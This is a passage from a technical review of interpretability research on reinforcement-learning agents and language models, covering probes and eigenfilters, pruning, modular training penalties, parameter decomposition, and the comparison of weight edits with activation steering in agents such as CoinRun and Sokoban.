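An agent that reliably follows the cheese would score close to 1, and an agent that ignores it would score 0. The researcher should also record how often the agent walks into walls. If the cheese score fell while the agent still moved competently, the filters would matter for finding cheese in particular. If both measures got worse, the ablation might have damaged the network more generally.

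Other pairs of eigenfilters with equally large contributions would provide a control, like the random probes that Bush and colleagues used in Sokoban.

If removing the filters had no effect, the agent might still be getting the cheese's position through the skip connection. The researcher could block that route by replacing the skip connection's activations along s₁ with those from the same maze without cheese. Other layers may have their own cheese filters, so it would be worth repeating the ablation in all six.

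The weights also support a prediction that can't be made from a probe for one square. A convolution applies the same filters everywhere, so removing these filters should make the agent less responsive to cheese at any position, including positions absent from the probe's training data. In the opposite test, adding the filters' usual response to cheese at an empty square should attract the agent there, much as Mini and colleagues redirected the maze agent by editing channel 55.

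Eigenfilters for different components of the probe can overlap. Oozeer and colleagues suggest comparing them but did not do so. Pearce and colleagues had the same problem with eigenvectors for different digits. They arranged ten of these as the rows of a matrix and computed its pseudoinverse, which gives ten patterns that each activate one eigenvector and leave the other nine at zero. Adding these patterns to images lowered the network's accuracy much more than adding scrambled versions did. A version of this behavioural test for mazes could help separate overlapping filters.

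### When a probe's sources do not drive behaviour

Later research on language models gives a reason to run this experiment. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) also start from a probe and look for the parts of the network that feed it. They replace some of a model's layers with transcoders, whose sparse features are easier to label, and trace which features raise the probe's score on a given prompt. In a separate trace, they find which features lead the model to choose its next word. They then remove features that appear in only one of the traces to test whether the two sets have different functions.

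For a toxicity probe on the model Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that fed only the probe lowered its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 but never changed the next word. Removing the features that fed only the next word always changed that word but barely lowered the probe's score, to 101.8. The separation was less clean for a truthfulness probe, where removing the probe's features changed the next word in 25% of cases. In a second model, removing the truthfulness probe's features barely changed its score, so the tracing does not always find what a probe depends on.

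*Decodability is Not Causality* found a similar split with sparse autoencoders. Features aligned only with a probe had more effect on the probe's reading than features that also influenced the model's answers. Removing the shared features changed the answers, but mostly from "true" to "false", whether or not "false" was correct.

Like the toxicity features, the cheese filters could feed the probe without affecting the next action. This may be less likely in a maze agent, where representing cheese has little use except for finding it. But several parts of the network may carry the same information, and the agent may use only some of them.

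### Using sparse features in place of probes

Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that they found the eigenfilters very hard to interpret without data. The weights show exactly how the layer computes a direction, but the protocol needs recorded mazes to train the probe that supplies the direction, and again to interpret it by seeing what the filters respond to.

Pearce and colleagues show how a researcher could label the inputs of a bilinear layer as well as its outputs. If d is an output feature and e and e′ are input features, each a list of numbers, then the weight with which the two inputs jointly affect the output is

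sum over a, i and j of d_a × B_aij × e_i × e′_j

where B_aij is the layer's weight from inputs i and j to output a. They used this calculation to trace the inputs of the "not" feature described earlier. In a bilinear agent, it could give the weight with which "cheese to the right" and "open square to the right" together favour moving right. This would be easier to understand than an eigenfilter with 288 unlabelled entries.

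The features would have to capture what the agent uses, and good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on two models that control robots. In a middle layer of one of them, OpenVLA, the autoencoder explained 99.9% of the variance in the activations. But when its reconstruction replaced the original activations, the robot's success rate fell from 68% to zero. In the other model, π0.5, success stayed above 95% in every layer tested. A weight decomposition built on the features from that OpenVLA layer would be exact but still omit information the model needs to control the robot.

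Work on chess has gone furthest in connecting sparse features to an agent's moves, but it measures the connections instead of reading them from weights. In the position described earlier, where White's queen can give checkmate on h7, Lin and colleagues also identified a feature for squares that Black's rook defends. The feature was not active on h7, which the rook doesn't defend. When they copied its activation to h7, the probability of the checkmating move fell from 28.8% to 9.3%, as expected if the network now treated the square as defended. The cheese filters lack this kind of behavioural evidence. However, the measured connections apply to one position at a time, while an eigenfilter is the same in every maze.

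Many robot controllers began as models that produce text, which gave Häon and colleagues a shortcut: they could label neurons with words. The labels did not determine how much a neuron affected the robot's movement. When they activated neurons associated with "up" in the early layers only, the robot arm's average displacement along the relevant axis was 0.007, compared with 0.086 for late layers and 0.098 for all layers. An agent trained from scratch on mazes has no vocabulary, so its only ready-made labels are the names of its moves.

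## Sparse weights, modules and parameter decomposition

The cheese eigenfilters were hard to interpret because each had 288 weights. Researchers can make weights easier to read by changing a network's architecture, as with bilinear layers, by removing most of the weights from an ordinary network, or by splitting the weights into parts that the network uses at different times.

### Pruning and the observations a task needs

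Pruning a network means permanently setting some of its weights to zero. Much pruning research starts from the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains a much smaller one that could have learned the task on its own from the same starting weights. In *Playing the lottery with rewards and multiple languages*, Yu, Edunov and colleagues (2019) found such subnetworks in agents trained by reinforcement learning.

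In *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler (2021) trained agents, removed the 20% of each agent's weights closest to zero, reset the rest to their starting values and trained again. Ten rounds of this leave about 11% of the weights. In agents without convolutional layers, shuffling the starting values within each layer usually did little harm, but shuffling which connections had survived made the agents fail after much less pruning. So most of the benefit came from the pattern of connections, although starting values mattered more in convolutional agents.

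Pruning often removed every connection from an input, so the agent no longer observed it at all.

| Task | What pruning removed | What survived |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole (balance a pole on a cart) | The cart's position and velocity | The pole's angle and angular velocity |
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part pendulum) | Sines and cosines of the angles | The two angular velocities |
| Maze with patrolling enemies | Enemy signals for squares they can't enter | Enemy signals for squares they can enter |
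| Space Invaders | Enemy bullets more than a step away | Bullets about to hit |
| Walker2D (simulated walking) | 11 of 22 inputs | 11 inputs |
| Ant (simulated walking) | 6 of 28 inputs | 22 inputs |

As a check, Vischer and colleagues trained unpruned networks on only the inputs that survived pruning. In the maze, these agents learned as quickly as agents given every input. The reduced inputs were also enough for Cart-Pole and Acrobot.

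This is good evidence about what the tasks require, but an unpruned agent may use more than that. In the platform game where the coin is always at the end of the level, an agent can earn every reward without seeing the coin. Pruning could remove its response to coins without reducing its reward, so the pruned agent wouldn't show how the original responds to a coin in a new place. Which inputs are enough also depends on the scoring. Vischer and colleagues explain the Cart-Pole result by Newton's laws, under which the cart's position and steady motion don't affect the pole. But the standard version of the task also ends if the cart leaves its track, and an agent that observes only the pole can't detect when the edge is near.

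The size of a weight is an imperfect guide to its importance. In the hypothetical unit ReLU(g − 2w + 3r), the largest weight is on an input that is always 0, so pruning would remove it last. The inputs for squares that enemies never enter are also always 0, so training doesn't change their weights, and when pruning removes them depends on how large they were at the start. Vischer and colleagues found that the choice of starting weights affected which inputs disappeared. In the control tasks, a common initialization scheme gave poor results until they made the input layer's starting weights ten times smaller. They also found it hard to judge whether the surviving connections in later layers have a similar meaning.

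Agents that learned by imitating an expert tolerated more pruning than agents that learned from reward. Some weights in a reward-trained agent may therefore help it learn but be unnecessary for playing well, which is another reason not to expect every weight to serve a purpose in the trained agent.

### A penalty on long connections

In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) tried to train agents whose weights form separate groups, or modules, with different functions. They trained policies with two hidden layers of 32 units on three tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds. In the first, the agent must reach the correct one of two keys on a 4×4 grid. In the second, it must reach a goal while avoiding three moving obstacles. The third is a three-dimensional version of the second on a 3×3×2 grid. The agent receives each object's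 coordinates relative to itself and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the target and 0 otherwise, so its average return equals its success rate.

The researchers gave every unit a position on a flat map, with one row per layer, and added a penalty for connections to the training objective:

penalty = λ × sum over i and j of log(1 + (d_ij − 0.95) × |w_ij|)

Here w_ij is the weight between units i and j, d_ij is the distance between them, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Distances between neighbouring layers range from 1 to about 1.41, so a small weight on the longest connection is penalised about nine times as much as one on the shortest. Because of the logarithm, a few strong connections add less to the penalty than many weak ones. Ignoring distance, two weights of 1 add 2 × log 2 = 1.39, while one weight of 2 adds log 3 = 1.10.

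A useful connection might incur a large penalty only because its two units happened to start far apart. So during training, the researchers regularly took the ten most strongly connected units in each layer and swapped each with whichever unit in the same layer reduced the penalty most. Swapping doesn't change the network's output, since the order of units within a layer is arbitrary, but it lowers the penalty for keeping important connections.

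After 4 million frames, they pruned weights smaller than 1% of the largest in their layer, along with units that had very weak connections. They then trained the network for another 2 million frames without the penalty.

The resulting policies had roughly one module for each axis of movement. One module connected horizontal coordinates to the left and right actions, and another connected vertical coordinates to up and down. In the key task, both modules also received the identity of the correct key, which the agent needs to choose a direction on either axis. The observations made this division easy because they listed the coordinates of each axis separately. An agent that sees only an image would first have to compute the coordinates, and its modules might separate the axes much less clearly.

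### Finding modules from weights and activations

To find modules automatically, Soligo and colleagues started with Louvain community detection, an algorithm for finding groups in any network of connections. It looks for the grouping that maximises

Q = (1/2m) × sum over pairs i, j in the same group of (A_ij − k_i k_j / 2m)

where A_ij is the strength of the connection between i and j, k_i is the total strength of unit i's connections, and m is the total for the whole network. The subtracted term is the strength expected if connections were random. This works poorly on layered networks, where units connect only to neighbouring layers and each input may feed many units. The algorithm tends to cut a module that spans several layers into pieces.

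The researchers therefore merged neighbouring groups, using two scores to decide which merges to make. A module's isolation is the share of its connection strength that stays inside it:

isolation = inside / (inside + crossing)

The other score, agreement, compares the grouping with a second one based on activations. The second grouping comes from running the agent for 10,000 episodes, calculating the correlation between every pair of units, and applying Louvain to the correlations. The adjusted Rand index measures how well the two groupings agree, with 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. The algorithm keeps merging groups as long as the sum of isolation and agreement rises.

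Merging raised average isolation from 0.72 to 0.89 and average agreement from 0.31 to 0.65. Soligo and colleagues report these increases as 16.8% and 33.7%, meaning percentage points. Some increase was inevitable, because the algorithm accepts only merges that raise the sum of the two scores. The scores show that the standard algorithm had divided the networks too finely, but determining what the modules do requires other evidence.

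### Changing a module's weights before play

That evidence comes from three example networks, in which the researchers disabled one module at a time by setting all its weights to −50, then ran 10,000 episodes. The key task appears twice, with a strong penalty (λ = 0.12) and a weak one (λ = 0.02).

| Network and original return | Module's axis | Moves on that axis, before | Moves on that axis, after | Return after |
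|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D obstacles, 0.77 | Forward/backward | 36.1% | 6.3% | 0.40 |
| 3D obstacles, 0.77 | Left/right | 42.6% | 6.2% | 0.45 |
| 3D obstacles, 0.77 | Up/down | 21.3% | 6.0% | 0.53 |
| Keys, strong penalty, 0.94 | Up/down | 51.0% | 2.4% | 0.35 |
| Keys, strong penalty, 0.94 | Left/right | 49.0% | 3.0% | 0.39 |
| Keys, weak penalty, 0.99 | Up/down | 50.1% | 4.8% | 0.40 |
| Keys, weak penalty, 0.99 | Left/right | 49.9% | 28.0% | 0.16 |

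Disabling each module suppressed moves along its own axis, which general damage would be unlikely to do. The exception is the left/right module in the network with the weak penalty. With it disabled, the agent still made many left and right moves, but its return fell more than with any other change in the table, so this module must also have affected other decisions.

Soligo and colleagues go further and conclude that the remaining modules still make good decisions, because the share of moves ending in failure did not rise in the obstacle tasks. This measure is misleading, since an agent with a disabled module makes many more moves per episode. When the forward/backward module was disabled, the 3D agent's average episode grew from about 3 moves to about 25. The share of moves ending in failure fell from 8.9% to 2.4%, but the share of episodes ending in failure rose from 23% to 60%. Some of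 these failures are expected, because an agent that rarely moves forward or backward will struggle to reach targets in those directions, but the figures still don't show that the rest of the policy is intact.

Reversing the sign of a module's weights did more harm than disabling it. The 3D agent's average return fell to 0.21 with reversed modules, compared with 0.46 with disabled ones. In the strongly penalised key network, the agent with a reversed up/down module moved up or down 98.6% of the time and almost never reached the key that way. The researchers expect such crude changes to work less well in larger networks whose modules are less separate, where editing activations may be more informative.

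### What the penalty removes

The average return fell as the penalty grew. At the penalty strength where modules first appeared, the return was 11.4% lower in the flat obstacle task, 12.5% lower in the 3D version and 0.8% lower in the key task. The networks also had 89% to 96.5% fewer weights.

As the penalty increased, the policies in the obstacle tasks relied increasingly on the goal's coordinates, and eventually on nothing else. They became easier to interpret partly because they had stopped avoiding obstacles. A simple diagram of such a network would be accurate, but it would describe a different policy from the one learned without the penalty.

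The researchers also trained a Pong agent that could win every point with as few as 37 weights, compared with 435 in an ordinary network. The remaining weights showed that the agent relied heavily on the position of the opponent's paddle. The opponent always follows the ball, so its paddle's position is a good stand-in for the ball's, but an agent that relies on it could fail against an opponent that plays differently. Agents trained without this input could still win every point. Other researchers had already found the same reliance in a different kind of Pong agent, so the penalty probably didn't cause it.

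### Splitting a trained network into components

Parameter decomposition starts from a finished network and leaves it unchanged. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, write the network's weights as a sum of components, each of which is a set of weights for the whole network. They train the components to meet three requirements:

- The components add up to the original weights.
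- As few of them as possible are needed to reproduce the output for any one input.
- Each component is simple, meaning that it involves few layers and few directions within each layer.

They tested the method on small networks whose workings they already knew. One network compresses five inputs into two units and then reconstructs them. Its first weight matrix has two rows and five columns, so singular value decomposition gives at most two components. But since usually only a few inputs are active at once, the natural division is into five columns, one per input. The method recovered the directions of all five columns almost exactly, but their magnitudes were about 11% too small.

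It was also slow, because each component was as large as the network, and hard to tune, because the researcher had to choose in advance how many components would be active. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) replaced the full-sized components with smaller pieces and learned how important each piece is for each input. They also corrected an earlier result on a toy network that computes 100 functions with 50 ReLU units. Braun and colleagues had split its output weights into about 100 components, one per function, but Bushnaq and colleagues found that these weights act together as a single component. They attribute the earlier result to a poor choice for the number of active components, which suggests that a neat decomposition can be wrong even in a network small enough to check.

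Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the method to a small language model. They write each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece u_c v_cᵀ reads the input along the direction v_c and writes its result along u_c. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, and Δ is whatever they leave out. Another network predicts each piece's importance g_c(x), from 0 to 1, for the input x. Training then multiplies each piece by a number m_c between g_c(x) and 1, and tries to keep the model's output the same. A piece with importance 1 must stay intact, while a piece with importance 0 may be removed completely, partly or not at all. The quantity to minimise is a weighted sum of five terms:

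- the change in output when the m_c are random
- the change in output when a search chooses the most damaging m_c
- the total importance of the pieces
- an extra penalty on pieces that are important for many inputs
- the size of Δ

The search for damaging values guards against dismissing pieces as unnecessary because they cancel each other out. For example, one channel marks where a mouse can step right, and its two eigenfilters cancel when only one of the squares is open. A test that always removed both together would wrongly class them as unnecessary in that case, even though removing only one changes the output.

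The model had four layers and 67 million parameters. Of 38,912 available pieces, about 10,000 remained in use, and an average of 205 had any importance at a given position in the text. Running the model with only those pieces raised its loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The description is compact but misses much of the model's ability. A 20-step search for damaging combinations of pieces made the outputs differ moderately from the original model's, and a 160-step search made them differ drastically.

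Larger models have been harder to decompose. *Weights Read and Write Features* argues that weights alone don't determine a unique decomposition, because a matrix can usually be divided in many ways. Its method ties each piece to a feature of the activations. In its test of interpretability, a language model had to pick the odd one out of five texts, four in which the same piece was active and one taken from a different piece. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

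| Model | Bushnaq and colleagues' method | Pieces tied to activation features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% |

The competing method's developers ran this comparison on one matrix per model, so it may understate what the older method can do. It still suggests that using activations helps to find a useful way to divide the weights.

### Decomposing an agent

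Nobody appears to have published a parameter decomposition of a reinforcement learning agent. The Sokoban and maze agents are small enough for it, since both are much smaller than the 67-million-parameter language model, and the method doesn't require a particular architecture. A researcher could use it to study which pieces an agent needs to produce its move probabilities on each board.

The answer would depend on the boards. Suppose the imaginary maze unit had one component for each weight. Removing the −2 or the 3 would change nothing in the recorded games, so both weights would count as unnecessary in a decomposition trained on those games. The −2 does matter, however, when a wall blocks the way to the goal. Both weights would still be included in the total, but the decomposition would not show any difference between them.

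The maze agent poses a similar problem. If one set of weights draws it to the cheese and another draws it to the corner, it may use both sets in every training maze, and the decomposition would then be unlikely to separate them. Telling them apart would require mazes with the cheese away from the corner.

### From readable networks to ordinary ones

If a readable agent plays well enough, its designers can accept some loss of return and use it in place of an ordinary one. Using it to explain ordinary agents requires evidence that they work in a similar way. In Soligo and colleagues' networks, agreement between the modules found from weights and those found from activations averaged only 0.24 under the weakest penalty in their table, compared with 0.83 under one of the strongest. Soligo and colleagues consider this score less reliable for densely connected networks, but the low agreement gives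 little reason to expect equally clear modules in an agent trained without a penalty.

Work on language models offers a better test. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on computer code and kept only the largest weights after every training step, until as few as one in a thousand remained. The circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss. One circuit used 12 parts and 9 connections to close a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark.

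Another circuit counted how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers correctly predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close its brackets wrongly. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. This is useful evidence that findings from networks trained to be readable can carry over to ordinary ones, though the ordinary models might fail on long lists for another reason.

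Even in very sparse models, most individual weights are hard to explain. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time and had a language model write a rule for when the weight mattered. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied, and separately only where it didn't. A good rule should recover most of the weight's effect in the first test and little in the second. About 15% and 10% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models had a rule that held up reliably on new text, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models.

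Sparse training also takes substantially more computation than ordinary training, according to Barez and colleagues, who report that it is hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. These limits matter less for small game-playing agents than for language models.

Gao and colleagues propose more direct links, called bridges. They train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with maps that translate between the two models' activations before each attention and ReLU-like layer. Computations that start in one model and finish in the other must still produce the ordinary model's output. Their results are preliminary, but the same approach could test a readable copy of the maze agent. If researchers could see in the copy how the agent chooses between the cheese and the corner, they could edit the corresponding activations in the original and check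 whether its choice changed as predicted.

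## Editing weights compared with editing activations

Researchers can change a trained agent by editing its weights once or by editing its activations every time it runs. In several common cases, the two methods give exactly the same outputs.

### When the two edits are the same

Suppose a layer computes Wx + b, where x is its input, W its weights and b its biases.

| Edit to activations | Edit to weights with the same effect |
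|---|---|
| Add v to the layer's output | Change b to b + v |
| Remove the direction v from the layer's input | Change W to W(I − vvᵀ/\|v\|²) |
| Multiply the layer's input by s | Change W to sW |

The first row covers ordinary steering vectors. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this equivalence to treat steering as a special case of changing a model's parameters. In the game Heist, for example, adding 4.8 to every activation in one convolutional layer sent the agent to the green key. Raising each of that layer's biases by 4.8 would have had the same effect.

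In the second row, I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged, and subtracting vvᵀ/|v|² from it removes the part of the input that lies along v. For example, if a unit has weights (3, 1) and v is (1, 1), the edited weights are (1, −1). The unit's output then falls from 8 to 0 for the input (2, 2), which lies along v, and stays at 2 for the input (1, −1), which is perpendicular to v.

Editing W in the second or third row affects only the path into this layer. Any other layer that reads x still receives the original values. A researcher can therefore change one connection and keep the activations on both sides of it. For example, when Taufeeque and colleagues cut the kernels between "box down" and "box right" in the Sokoban agent, both competing routes stayed in the plan. Setting the "box down" activations to zero would have damaged both routes, because each includes downward pushes.

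### Where the two edits differ

A convolutional layer has one bias per channel and adds it at every position. The cheese vector has a different value at each of 256 positions in each of 128 channels, so changing the 128 biases can't reproduce it. But if the next layer is fully connected, adding a vector v to its input is equivalent to adding Wv to its bias, even if v is tied to one location, because W(x + v) + b = Wx + (b + Wv).

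Other edits depend on what is happening in the game. Bush and colleagues added a direction at one square of a Sokoban board and stopped once the agent had used it. To do that, a program must track the game and have access to the activations at each step.

A weight edit can also change a layer's output by an amount that depends on the input, which adding a fixed vector can't do. Changing W by ΔW changes the output for input x by ΔWx. A program could compute ΔWx at each step and add it to the activations instead, but that would be equivalent to editing the weights.

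Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, compared the two methods in language models, using steering that multiplies a block's output by a learned matrix. They derived a general equivalence between weight changes and activation changes, but it holds only approximately, for small changes. It breaks down in blocks with a skip connection, which compute x + F(x). Training the output weights of F can change F(x) but leaves x alone, while steering after the block changes both together. With F(x) = ReLU(x), this gives:

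| x | Original output | F doubled by a weight edit | Output doubled by steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

No single multiplier turns the original outputs into −1 and 3, and no rescaling of F turns them into −2 and 4. In practice, though, steering came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of retraining every weight, on average, while training only 0.04% as many parameters. Training both together improved on the better method by up to 3.8%.

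### Blinding the CoinRun agent

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues removed a direction from the weights of their CoinRun agent to make it blind to chosen hazards. The directions came from features they had found by factorising attributions in the third convolutional layer. They removed the direction for buzzsaws from one agent and the direction for enemies moving left from another.

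They then edited the fourth convolutional layer. Its kernels connect 32 input channels to 32 output channels over a 5×5 area, so its weights form 25 matrices of size 32×32. They multiplied each matrix by I − vvᵀ/|v|², so that the layer no longer responded to the part of its input along v. Since each v was close to a single channel, the edit was roughly the same as setting 800 of the layer's 25,600 weights to zero.

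A pooling step between the two layers combines neighbouring values in each channel by squaring them. Removing a mixture of channels after pooling can therefore give a different result from removing it before. The order makes no difference for a single channel, so the edit came close to deleting the feature where the researchers had found it.

They tested each agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what it hit when it failed. They also tested the original agent on levels with invisible buzzsaws.

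| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The buzzsaw edit made collisions with buzzsaws 34 times as common and had no clear effect on other failures. This is strong evidence that the feature represents buzzsaws and that the agent uses it to avoid them. The other edit was less selective, since it made collisions with enemies moving right eight times as common. Enemies can turn round, so an agent that fails to see one approaching may hit it after it turns.

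Neither edit made the agent completely blind. The buzzsaw edit caused about 39% as many extra collisions as making the buzzsaws invisible did. Repeating the procedure raised this to about 50%, and the researchers could not go further without harming the agent's other abilities. They concluded that the agent has other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

### Strengthening the Sokoban agent's plans

Hilton and colleagues asked whether editing could improve an agent instead of only making it worse. Taufeeque and colleagues later used editing to improve the Sokoban agent, which fails on some large boards because its planned paths fade as they get longer. On a level with a zig-zag corridor, the agent solved sizes up to 15×15 and failed on every larger one.

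On the 40×40 version of the backtracking level, the plan could not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. To lengthen it, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied by 1.2 the kernels that each ConvLSTM layer applies to the output of the layer below and those it applies to its own previous output. The edited agent solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25 and the backtracking level up to 40×40.

Such a small change can matter so much because its effect compounds from square to square. If each square passes on 80% of its activation to the next, 3.5% of the signal is left after 15 squares. Multiplying the kernels by 1.2 raises the share to 96% per square, which leaves 54% after 15 squares. The signal still fades, and the edited agent did fail in the same way on much larger boards.

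With a factor of 1.4, each square would pass on 112% of the signal it receives, so the signal would grow until the network's gates limited it. When the researchers tried this factor on the 40×40 backtracking level, the plan got stuck in a loop and the agent couldn't backtrack. Elsewhere on the board, activations changed rapidly and apparently at random. Amplification at every square could plausibly keep such a loop going. The edit also leaves the encoder's kernels unchanged, so their signals about walls become weaker relative to the plan.

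The paper's main text gives 1.4 as the successful factor for the 40×40 level, but its appendix gives 1.2. The appendix is more likely to be right, because it describes the behaviour at both factors and shows the failure at 1.4. The main text also describes the edit as scaling the plan-extension kernels, but according to the appendix, scaling all the hidden-state kernels worked better than scaling only the path channels' kernels or every weight in the network. The channels outside the plan therefore seem to help carry it over long distances, but the researchers have not explained how.

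These results cover two level designs, and the researchers do not report how often the edited agent solves ordinary 10×10 levels. The tests also combined weight-based and activation-based interpretability. On the larger boards, a 135-parameter probe again replaced the agent's final block. The probe had predicted the agent's next action with 77.9% accuracy.

### Persistence, side effects and the knowledge needed

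*SALVE* (2025) contrasts steering, which lasts only while the network runs, with permanent changes to weights. Its method finds features with a sparse autoencoder, then strengthens or weakens those features by editing the weights. An agent with edited weights needs no extra code and behaves the same way for everyone who runs it, whereas a steered agent goes back to its original behaviour if someone copies its weights without the steering program. Temporary steering is convenient for experiments because a researcher can switch it on for a few moves and compare the results.

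Any weight edit is reversible with a copy of the original weights. Without a copy, only some edits are. Dividing the Sokoban kernels by 1.2 restores them, but removing a direction loses information. In the earlier example, the edit changed the weights (3, 1) to (1, −1). It would also change (2, 0) to (1, −1), so the original pair can't be recovered from the edited weights alone.

Neither method is clearly safer. Xu and colleagues applied steering vectors and two kinds of weight change to two language models at varying strengths. With all three, stronger edits made the models favour the intended concept more, until the effect levelled off. The models wrote the most coherent, relevant text with little or no editing, and their text got worse as the strength increased. Xu and colleagues suggest that strong edits produce activations unlike those the later layers learned to handle. The Sokoban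 agent's chaotic activity at 1.4 fits this explanation, although they did not test agents. The same risk applies when researchers exaggerate a weight difference from training, as some have done with language models.

The edits also required different knowledge. Mini and colleagues could compute the cheese vector by running the network twice, without knowing what any weight did. The CoinRun edit required a labelled feature and the location of the kernels that take it as input. The Sokoban edit required knowing that the hidden-state kernels extend the plan, but the researchers didn't need to understand each kernel because they scaled them all by the same factor. For both weight edits, the researchers used recorded activations to decide which weights to change.

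### Weights that a language model writes

In late 2026, researchers began asking language models to edit weights directly. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks as text. One network controlled a car that drove into a ramp and stalled. GPT-6 Astra changed 3.5% of the network's 171,664 weights in a single reply, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes.

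A language model may repair a network without understanding the original. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that when an edit improves a score, the model may have found it by search. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, tested a different explanation by examining the edits. Claude Opus 5.5 received the weights, environment code and one recorded episode for each of two failing agents, but it could not run anything.

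One agent had to drive an underpowered car up a hill, which requires rocking back and forth to gain speed, but it always pushed right. Claude identified this problem, and all five of its attempts raised the success rate from 0% to at least 99.9%. In every attempt, Claude turned one hidden unit into a detector of the car's direction and made the car push that way. In four of them, it also disconnected the other units in the second hidden layer. The second agent hovered above the ground and never landed. Claude replaced its controller with a standard one that it remembered from the software library, and in the best attempt the agent landed between the flags in 85.6% of episodes.

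Kundu therefore describes the edits as "grafted controllers, not repairs". They show that Claude can diagnose a simple fault and write working weights, but they are weak evidence that it can work out what a trained agent's weights do, because most of them bypassed those weights. According to Kundu, the original car edit instead added a path that operates only until the car clears the ramp, after which the trained network takes over again.

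### Checking the behaviour instead

In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had language models write all the weights of small policies and used the model checker Storm to verify them. The user must supply a complete formal description of the task, including the probability of every outcome. The software runs the policy in each state it can reach, and Storm computes the probability that the policy meets a requirement, without anyone having to interpret the weights or activations.

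Writing such weights by hand is possible because ReLU units can express exact rules. If f is a whole number, such as the fuel left in a taxi, then

ReLU(f − 2) − ReLU(f − 3)

is 1 when f is at least 3 and 0 otherwise. If g₁ and g₂ are two tests of this kind, ReLU(g₁ + g₂ − 1) is 1 only when both are true. A large weight from that unit to an action makes the policy choose the action under those conditions.

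Two language models each wrote policies for three tasks, three times per task. All 18 policies achieved the best possible probability of success before any feedback. The hardest task was to drive a taxi on a 5×5 grid, deliver two passengers and refuel on the way.

Gross then added a safety requirement that, until both deliveries are complete, the taxi must never carry a passenger while it has less than 4 units of fuel. In one run, the first policy met this requirement with probability 1. The language model then edited the weights so that the policy matched a list of optimal actions more closely. This raised the policy's accuracy from 37.9% to 98.4% of states, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. After one round of feedback from the model checker, the language model restored the probability to 1. Accuracy was a poor guide to whether the policy met the requirement because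 it counts every state equally, including those the taxi never enters, while a single wrong action on the taxi's usual route can break the requirement.

Model checking can miss faults in states that the modelled task never reaches. Gross checked the six taxi policies written for two deliveries on a task with three. Four still succeeded with probability 1, but the other two had a success probability of 0. Their faults were in states that occur only after the second delivery, when the original task had already ended. Model checking also requires a complete model of the task. The largest task that Gross tested had 16,496 states, and the networks had at most two hidden layers of 32 units.

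## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

A game-playing agent usually starts from random weights, so comparing its weights before and after training says little about what it learned. A language model has already learned to predict text before reinforcement learning begins. It has often also learned to imitate written answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Developers sometimes publish the weights from before and after reinforcement learning, and anyone can then compute the weight difference:

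ΔW = W_after − W_before

Everything the model learned earlier and kept unchanged cancels out, which leaves only the changes from reinforcement learning.

In most of the research below, the reward comes from a program that checks the answer to a maths problem or runs the model's code on tests. The model generates answers, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. The most common algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same question, so it doesn't need the value output that an older algorithm, PPO, usually has.

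The weight difference does not fully describe how a layer's output changed, because the layer's input changes too. If the input was a before training and is a′ afterwards, the output changes by

W_after a′ − W_before a = ΔW a′ + W_before(a′ − a)

The first term comes from the layer's own new weights and the second from changes in earlier layers. A small ΔW can also make the model rely more on a skill it already had. The weights for that skill would then not appear in ΔW.

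### How many weights change

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models from before and after reinforcement learning. They counted a weight as unchanged if it differed by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning.

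The changed weights were spread over nearly all of the model's matrices, and the weight differences had over 99% of the maximum possible rank. A change can be both sparse and full-rank. For example, adding 1 to each diagonal entry of a 1,000×1,000 matrix changes only 0.1% of its entries, but the change has rank 1,000.

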